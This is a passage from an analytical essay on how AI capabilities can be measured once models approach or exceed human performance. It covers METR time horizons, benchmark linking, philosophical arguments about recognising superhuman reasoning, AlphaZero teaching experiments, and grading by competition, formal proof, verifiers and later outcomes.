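Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is item response theory with human time as the measure of difficulty. If *α* is 6 and *β* is 1, the chance is 50 percent when log<sub>2</sub> *t* is 6, so the model's 50 percent horizon is 64 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon is about 24 minutes.

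Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They give GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance on each two-hour task.

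Human time is an easy unit to understand, but METR's formula assumes that every doubling of it makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, they found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

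The unit also depends on who is timed. METR's contractors have about five years of experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task in much less time. METR had no usable timings for 29 percent of the tasks, often because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

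ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in task lengths as large as the typical difference between test-takers would multiply or divide all the horizons by 2.3. METR also leaves out the people who failed, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, and including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same number shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

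In 2026 models reached the top of this scale. METR's January version had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), and METR's *February 2026 progress report* called that version "nearly saturated". To find where a model's success rate falls to 50 percent, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the collection, according to Understanding AI. METR could tell that the model was better than earlier ones but not by how much. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

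Near the top of the scale, the statistical method also starts to affect the result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its calculations that spring lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of older models by less. On 8 May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

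The obvious remedy was to add longer tasks. METR had already tried this with Epoch AI in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models write large software packages from scratch. But models had apparently saturated part of it while it was still in development, METR said in a reply quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat*. In November METR published results from a new collection of much longer tasks, in a report whose title describes AI capabilities as "harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

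At that rate the horizon would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months. Timing four people on one such task would take four years of work in total, and when the results were ready a year later, the horizon would be ten times longer. METR will increasingly have to estimate how long people would take, and estimates are harder to check than timings. Short tasks can't be added together to make a long one. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. There is also no human time to measure for a problem that no person has ever solved.

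The new collection also includes tasks that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are far from saturated, but people have to judge the results, so the tasks will work only as long as the judges can recognise an answer better than their own.

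### Linking benchmarks to each other

A scale can continue above the best person if differences in ability can be measured without human players, as they can with chess ratings. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in a hundred games. Games against people are therefore of little use for measuring the strength of a program that nearly always beats them, but games against other programs still work.

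The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the idea to benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which is a close relative of item response theory. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores on it rise with capability:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−slope × (capability − difficulty)</sup>)

A program then finds the values that best fit all the known scores, which requires no data on human performance. Suppose every slope is 1, and set the difficulty of the first benchmark at 0. Model X gets 50 percent on it, so its capability is 0. Model Y gets 95 percent, so its capability is 3. Y gets 27 percent on a second benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. Model Z gets 88 percent on the second benchmark, so its capability is 6. The first benchmark could hardly have distinguished Z from a model of capability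 8, since their scores on it would be 99.8 and 99.97 percent.

The calculation depends on Y, which connects the two benchmarks. If Y's developer had trained it specifically for the second benchmark and Y had scored 50 percent on it, that benchmark's difficulty would seem to be 3 and Z's capability 5. With nearly 40 benchmarks and many models, such errors partly cancel out, unless most developers train for the same new benchmarks.

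Even with linking, there must be tasks that models fail. If Z's successor gets everything right on every benchmark, a capability of 10 would fit its scores as well as a capability of 100. A new benchmark on which every model scores zero has the same problem, because its difficulty could be anything above a certain level. Epoch AI therefore has to keep finding tasks that the best models solve some of the time, and someone has to know what counts as a solution to each one.

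The units have no meaning outside the index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, even though the scores look like IQs. As with any index, the order also depends on the subject. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

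Converting the index's units into hours of human work is one way to give them meaning. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that the logarithm of METR's time horizon correlated highly with the index before METR's tasks became too easy. People have since extended that relationship to models that METR couldn't measure. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the results with figures from OpenAI and Google about their internal work. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This shows that an hour on a benchmark and an hour on the job are different units, and that nobody should use one to predict the other without checking. It doesn't show that the index ranks models wrongly, since real work is much messier than METR's original tasks.

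### For and against the human reference

That check is the best argument for keeping people in the measurement, because a scale that only compares models with each other can't show whether any of them meets a human standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

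Human reference points are also concrete. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most benchmark scales have no natural units, with exceptions such as METR's hours or the time people save by using AI. *How to game the METR plot* criticises METR for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long when the best models' horizons were in that range, but agrees that long tasks are a better guide to automation. An employer wants to know whether an AI can do a job a person does now. Someone worried about cyberattacks wants to know whether an AI can break into systems that human experts defend. In both cases people are part of the situation, so it would be odd to leave them out of the measurement.

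The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen (not the Chen who defines intelligence as prediction with benefit), Belkin and two colleagues think people apply the human standard unfairly. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they argue that AI has already reached general intelligence by any reasonable standard. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main arguments. They say we judge other people to be intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and on much weaker evidence than language models now provide. They think we can recognise clear cases of intelligence even though there is no exact threshold. They argue that a body can't be necessary, because a disembodied alien that communicated by radio would count as intelligent. They also deny that slow learners are less intelligent, since a chess master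 who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took one year. François Chollet would disagree with this last point, because he measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

In a Daily Nous discussion of the commentary, the philosopher Daniel Story raised a good objection. He points out that the commentary starts from an anthropocentric definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and then dismisses the demand for a body as anthropocentric. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the alien doesn't meet the definition. A defender could reply that a system may fail at a few tasks, but would then have to say which ones don't matter.

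Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. His example is an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible message. In principle, the table could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. When a person gives a good answer, we also know that a human brain produced it, and Maudlin considers it reasonable to use that knowledge. The example counts against the view that intelligence is a hidden cause of good performance. It has less force if intelligence means performing well, because the table does perform well. It also gives testers no reason to distrust a score on new questions, because no such table could fit in the universe.

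The commentary's standard is an individual person of fairly ordinary ability. Even if its conclusion is right, it doesn't help measure intelligence above that level.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject human performance as the standard. They argue that people are specialists who evolved to be good at what kept them alive, and seem general to themselves only because they can't see the abilities they lack. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Programs that play far better aren't especially hard to write, so they conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans.

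Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right about people in practice, but the same is true of every machine, since machines also have limited time and memory. The argument therefore doesn't show that people are less general than machines.

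They also argue that no system can be good at everything, because a system that spreads limited energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. That would follow if skills had nothing in common, but a system that has learned arithmetic can use it in physics, accounting and cooking, and scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they can do and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. They want researchers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which they consider easier to assess than its performance on an ever-growing list of tasks. By this measure, a system that learned to run a power grid in a day would score higher than one that needed a year, even if both ended up equally good.

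The first half of the definition still uses people as the reference, both for the level a system has to exceed and for what counts as important. The second half, about things people can't do at all, drops the comparison without replacing it. People can't detect electrical fields in water, so a machine that detects them badly already exceeds every human. To measure how good such a machine is, or how fast it is learning, a tester needs some other way to tell better results from worse ones.

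## Whether people could recognise reasoning beyond their own

A teacher asks a class for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. One girl quickly answers 83 and 97. She noticed that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Her classmates may lack any of four abilities that people discussing superhuman intelligence often treat as one.

They may be unable to *produce* the reasoning, because they would never have thought of the trick with squares. They may be unable to *follow* her explanation, because they know no algebra. They may be unable to *check* the answer, although this takes only one multiplication. And they may not *notice* that she reasoned at all, because two numbers called out in class could be a lucky guess.

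Someone who fails at one of these may still manage the next. Many people who would never have found the trick can follow it, and a child who knows no algebra can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. A younger child who can't multiply may still notice that the girl isn't guessing after the teacher has accepted ten such answers in a row. The abilities don't always come in this order. You can follow an economist's argument that prices will fall next year, but you can't check the conclusion until then.

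People grade a machine by checking its answers, so they may still be able to measure its ability even if they couldn't produce or follow its reasoning.

### Minds with limits

The best-known argument for a limit on human understanding comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. Human minds are products of biology too, and McGinn sees no guarantee that they can grasp everything. A property can be real even if some kinds of mind are closed to it, just as the invisible parts of the spectrum are real.

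McGinn also imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind could never think of atoms, so it could never give any explanation that depends on them, though it might sense that something needed explaining. He believes people are in this position with consciousness.

Daniel Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, objected that the monkey is a bad example because it can't understand the questions about electrons, let alone the answers, and so isn't even baffled. He challenged McGinn to name a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely can't understand the answer. He added that our brains alone probably couldn't grasp long division, but that we do much of our thinking with pencils, paper and computers.

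Dennett also argued from language. Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor, on whom McGinn relies, hold that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, and Dennett asked why these would not include the sentences that state the solution to the problem of consciousness. This argument is weaker, because someone with perfect English can parse every sentence in a textbook of quantum field theory and learn nothing from it, and a grammatical sentence can be a million words long, too long for anyone to follow. Dennett himself accepts that some things may be forever beyond us, but he denies that McGinn has found one.

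Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". We may be able to state a theory and find out that it is true without being able to make intuitive sense of it. Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in two places at once, which hardly anyone can picture, yet physicists use its equations to make accurate predictions. A theory can also be easy to grasp but wrong, as Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy was.

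If they are right, people could accept a machine's theory because its predictions keep coming true, even if they would never have thought of it and can't make intuitive sense of it. But physicists can at least follow the mathematics of quantum theory line by line, and they know what a successful prediction looks like. We couldn't test a theory this way if its predictions were about things we had no concept of.

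In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argued for a limit on human understanding by imagining a species whose members all have a permanent mental age of nine. They can't understand relativity, and if one of them suspected that some truths were beyond them all, he would be right. We may stand in the same relation to some other mind. The comparison makes such a limit easy to conceive of, but it doesn't establish whether we have one. Such a limit would also restrict measurement less than understanding. Nine-year-olds can't design an aircraft, but they can see that it flies and tell which of two aircraft reaches a destination first.

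### A language nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) argued against the idea that other minds could have concepts entirely unlike ours. A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts for organising experience. Davidson proposed that two people have different schemes only if neither can translate the other's language. He then asked what could convince us that something was a language if we could translate none of it.

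We would first have to recognise an alien's sounds as speech. That means treating the alien as asserting things, which requires attributing detailed beliefs and intentions to it. Davidson thought we could hardly do this without translating what it says. He admitted that this doesn't settle the matter and added an argument about truth. An alien conceptual scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". But our best account of what makes the sentences of a foreign language true pairs each one with a sentence of our own that states when it is true. Without translation, we don't know what we are claiming when we call the alien's sentences true.

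Davidson doubts that a chain of translators would get around this. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't. Davidson asks how we know that the Saturnians are translating. If they tell us so, we should wonder whether we have translated them correctly. The same doubt arises when we rely on a weaker AI system to vouch for the reasoning of a stronger one. Testing the Saturnians' reports could reduce the doubt. If they told us that the Plutonians expected an eclipse on Tuesday, and such reports kept proving correct, we would have good evidence that Plutonian was a language, though Davidson would point out that we would also have translated a small part of it.

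When we only partly fail to understand someone, our shared beliefs help us find where the failure lies. If a friend with good eyesight calls the ketch in front of you a "yawl", you can conclude that he uses the word differently because you agree about nearly everything else. Davidson thinks we have to assume that others are right about most things before we can identify any disagreement.

Critics reply that children learn a first language without translating it from anything, so we might learn an alien one in the same way. Another problem is that if Nagel's nine-year-olds could use Davidson's argument to show that nobody has concepts radically beyond theirs, they would be wrong about us. Davidson could answer that they can translate much of what we say, such as "dinner is ready", so translation fails only in part. That answer protects his argument but makes it less reassuring, because we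 could likewise understand a machine's small talk perfectly and its physics not at all. Davidson held that nothing could force us to attribute such a difference to concepts instead of beliefs, but a tester who can't follow the physics is no better off either way.

Studies of chess programs have found this kind of partial overlap. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the numbers inside its network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent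 accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

### Given enough time and memory

The physicist David Deutsch denies that people have the kind of limit McGinn describes. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain. He argues that if an explanation is too long or complicated for a human brain, the obstacle is speed or memory, and computers can supply more of both. In his view, claiming that the explanation would still be beyond us with that help is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

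Deutsch's argument rests partly on a result from the theory of computation, that any universal computer can do whatever another can, given enough time and memory. A patient person with a pencil can carry out any program. If he works through a strong chess program by hand, he will eventually arrive at moves far better than his own, but he may have no idea why they are good. The result guarantees only that he can produce the moves, while Deutsch's claim requires that he can also follow the reasoning behind them.

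Deutsch can reply that explaining differs from simulating, since a good explanation leaves out most of the detail. This is often true, but he would need to show that every piece of successful reasoning has an explanation short enough for a person to follow. The rule about squares explains why 83 and 97 work, but there may be no comparable rule behind a chess move that is good only because of how several thousand continuations turn out.

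The qualification about time also matters in practice. Suppose a machine produces an argument of 10 billion simple steps. Someone who reads one step a second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, will finish in about 1,400 years. A team of 1,400 could divide up the work and finish in one year, but then no member would have followed the whole argument. So even if people could follow any argument "given enough time and memory", a tester with a deadline could not follow this one. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk's defence of human generality has the same weakness.

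If the only obstacle to understanding is an explanation's length, then better summaries, software and division of labour should steadily reduce it. If McGinn is right, some explanations will stay beyond our understanding however well a machine presents them. Nobody has found a way to tell from our own experience which is true, because an explanation we haven't understood yet looks the same in both cases.

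### Predicting the winner but not the moves

We might also fail to notice superhuman reasoning because it would look like noise to us. The better a program compresses a message, the fewer patterns remain in it, so the result looks almost random to someone who doesn't know how to decode it. The notes a machine writes for itself could look random too.

Its actions might also seem random one at a time, but their results wouldn't. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will get there.

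Yudkowsky calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence, and his editor rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the difficulty with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict each of Deep Blue's moves exactly, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. So if it plays better than you, you can't always predict its moves, though you can still predict that it will win.

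To show that these predictions are separate, Arbital introduces an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You expect the same from both players on any single move, but over a whole game you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to blunder. If you give a total probability of 5 percent in each position to moves that are in fact terrible, RandomBlue has only a 13 percent chance of getting through 40 moves without making one.

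When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, so your chances of winning have got worse, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue has probably improved them.

An observer needs to know the goal to reason like this. In losing chess, a chess variant, the player who gets rid of all their pieces wins. Anyone who took it for ordinary chess would think an expert was playing very badly. The observer also has to see the outcome. If there are no draws, a machine that is only as strong as its opponent has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning ten games in a row, so ten straight wins are good evidence of greater skill. If the machine instead recommends a policy whose effects take 20 years to appear, the observer has to wait that long for even the first result.

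Arbital relaxes the first requirement. If we found a huge alien machine with hard metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could infer that someone very intelligent had built it even if we didn't know what it was for, because moving energy efficiently is useful for almost any purpose. This is plausible, but it relies on our recognising that smaller goal. An engineer in 1800, who had never heard of superconductivity, would not have known that the cables moved energy efficiently. We might also infer a goal from past results, if a short description fits all of them and predicts new ones. But a stone rolling downhill also fits such a description, since it always ends up lower, so it helps to check whether the system finds another route when something blocks the first.

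The people who set a test choose the goal, so they don't have to guess it, but they do have to work out whether the machine has reached it. Games against people also can't show which of two programs is stronger if both always win. In some games, such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so no machine can play better than a careful person.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

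People can predict that a machine will win without following its reasoning. Experiments can partly answer whether they can also learn to reason as it does. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't have, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

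AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers treated a concept as a list of weights, *v*, that picks out something in those numbers. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with inferior lines that it had considered. They then looked for the smallest set of weights that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step:

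minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> such that *v* · *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>−</sup> for every step *t*

Here *z*<sup>+</sup> comes from the preferred line and *z*<sup>−</sup> from an inferior one, and ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping this sum small forces most of the weights to zero, so the concept contains little irrelevant information. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

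This method yields many concepts that are useless or already familiar, so the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which at first agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the relevant moves. They trained the weaker version on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on new ones. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. A second filter kept only concepts that could be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. It eliminated 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original concepts.

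Each grandmaster then worked on three or four of the surviving concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new ones. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
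|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that would otherwise have lost the game. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and described an idea in another of the puzzles as useful but "not natural". These players could follow at least some of the ideas they hadn't produced themselves.

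All four improved, but the numbers are very small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with this average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

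Unlike the experiment with the weaker program, the one with people had no control. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players at this level look for such moves anyway. Another group of equally strong players could separate these explanations by studying AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and then taking the same final test, but there are hardly enough such players in the world.

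The filters also made success more likely, because a concept reached the grandmasters only if a weaker program could learn it from examples. The results are therefore little evidence about the concepts that were filtered out. The grandmasters ranked in the top 0.004 percent of rated players, and an ordinary club player might have learned nothing from the same puzzles. AlphaZero and the grandmasters also had the same definition of winning, so a grandmaster who doubted one of its sacrifices could play on from the position and see who won.

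## Ways to grade answers better than the grader's own

People who test medical AI often use experts' opinions as the answer key, because doctors who disagree about a scan can't settle the matter by playing on, as chess players can. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* describes how this method fails when a system detects more than the experts do.

Suppose radiologists label 1,000 scans and find cancer in 50 of them, but miss it in ten others because it is too faint for any of them to see. A program that finds all 60 cancers would score 99 percent against their labels, because its ten extra finds would count as false alarms, while a program that copied the labels perfectly would score 100 percent. Careful reviewers can correct ordinary labeling mistakes, but even the best reviewers available would miss these ten cancers.

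Manheim also gives chess as an example. In 1970 testers could have asked grandmasters to grade a program's moves, and for decades the grades would have ranked programs correctly. By the late 1990s the method would have begun to fail, because grandmasters didn't always prefer the winning moves, and ten years later the grades would have been meaningless.

People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have produced, as the girl's classmates could by multiplying 83 by 97. The alternatives to expert labels are meant to make such checks possible for much harder questions.

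### Competition

Nobody has to judge a chess program's moves to find out how strong it is, because its Elo rating comes from wins and losses. If players A and B have ratings *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>*, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R<sub>B</sub>* − *R<sub>A</sub>*)/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. After a game, A's rating changes by *K* × (actual score − expected score), where *K* is a constant such as 10. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.64, so a win earns that player 3.6 points and a loss costs 6.4.

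Suppose a world champion rated 2800 plays one engine rated 3500 and another rated 3600. The champion's expected score is 0.017 per game against the first and 0.010 against the second. After 100 games against each, the champion will probably have a point or two from each match, which is almost no evidence of which engine is better. If there are no draws, the champion would need to play about 1,900 games against each engine for the expected difference in scores to be twice its standard error. When the engines play each other, the stronger one should score 64 percent, and about 50 games are enough to meet the same standard.

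According to Manheim, this is how we know that chess programs took about a decade after Deep Blue to become far better than the best humans. A grandmaster who lost to all of the programs couldn't have worked out the timing from those losses.

Few activities have rules that determine a winner. In Artificial Analysis' Elo ratings for business projects, language models pick the winners, so a strength they can't recognise doesn't raise a system's rating. Ratings also depend on which opponents a system has faced. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that simple strategies designed against a particular Go program can beat it even if it plays at a superhuman level. Such a program's rating is accurate for its usual opponents but greatly overstates its chances against one that exploits its weakness.

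### Formal proof

In mathematics, a program can check an answer without an opponent. Lean is a language for writing out statements and their proofs in full detail. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. This check doesn't depend on why the steps were chosen, so the kernel can check a proof by a student or by an AI system far better than any mathematician.

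People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. Someone who forgot this could prove that some natural number stays the same when you subtract 1, without realizing that this is true only because Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. A reader should also check that the proof doesn't rely on an extra axiom that assumes the conclusion. But the statement and its definitions may fit on a few pages even when the proof has hundreds of thousands of lines.

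One of the AI proofs of 2026 is about multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. The method taught in schools takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Over several decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. For *n* = 1,000,000, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps by a factor of about five, ignoring constant factors, which may be large. A tester using the experts' expectation as the answer key would have marked 9/4 wrong.

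Part of the result is a faster method of multiplying matrices, which OpenAI published in October. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), outside researchers have since re-proved that it works. The other part is that no method can be faster, including methods nobody has thought of. No experiment could establish this, so people have to rely on the proof. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, so mathematicians could know the result was correct long before they understood it well. By early December they had had less than two weeks to study the November paper.

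Lean can't determine whether a theorem matters. A computer could prove a million statements like 4,817 + 2 = 4,819, all of them correct and none worth reading. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the 1970s. They show that a quantity called the permanent, which has nearly the same formula as the much easier determinant, can't be calculated with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Lean's kernel confirmed that the proofs were valid, but it was the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow who judged the result's importance, calling it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

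Formal checking can also be stricter than the experts it replaces. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. But the method works only for claims that people can state in a formal language, which excludes claims like "this patient should have surgery".

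### Problems nobody has solved

If a program can check solutions, testers can set questions whose answers they don't know. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* is a benchmark of research problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Each problem has a program, called a verifier, that checks proposed solutions.

The need for a verifier limits which problems the benchmark can include. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the problems ask for concrete mathematical objects or algorithms, mostly in combinatorics and number theory, which leaves out many important questions. AI may be unusually good at this sort of problem, in which case a high score would exaggerate its ability in the rest of mathematics.

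People also still decide how much each solution is worth. Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort the problems by significance. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the first problem AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to settle it. Brian had rated it "Moderately Interesting". A problem may also stay open because few people have worked on it, and Epoch AI asks in *FrontierMath* how hard people had really tried to solve the problems AI had solved earlier.

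Epoch AI retires each problem once AI has solved it, so a later model can't get credit for the same solution, and the benchmark gradually runs out of problems. OpenAI is the only organisation that has bought access to the verifiers. With a verifier, a company can let a model make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes, so the resulting score belongs to the model and the verifier together.

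A related benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, uses 68 open problems that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty from the 652 on a website devoted to questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean on a budget of $300. Solved Erdős problems were already an informal measure of progress, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes, but a list of successes leaves out the failures. With the set and budget fixed, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent.

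The score depends heavily on the budget. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and $300 would pay for only a tiny fraction of that. So the 3 percent score measures what a model can do on a small budget, and is little evidence of the hardest problem it could solve. The highest possible score is also unknown, because some of the 68 conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms.

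### Later outcomes

Outside mathematics, testers can sometimes wait to see who was right. In breast-cancer screening, some women develop cancer before their next appointment. Testers can use these interval cancers to check how well the earlier scans were read, although some of the cancers grew quickly after the scan rather than being missed.

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for the pairs without it, a statistically significant difference, and they raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

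The percentage detected at screening is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Together, the published figures imply that the AI group's radiologists found about 29 percent more cancers at screening. Some of these might have grown too slowly ever to cause symptoms, and finding them raises the percentage without preventing any later cancer. Interval cancers are a better check in this respect, but they are rare, at fewer than two per thousand women. If AI really reduces them by 12 percent, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80 percent chance of confirming it. Even that trial would measure radiologists working with AI, not AI alone.

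An outcome is also no use unless someone compares it with the prediction. If a program marks a scan as cancer and the doctors disagree, Manheim doubts that anyone will check a year later whether the program was right.

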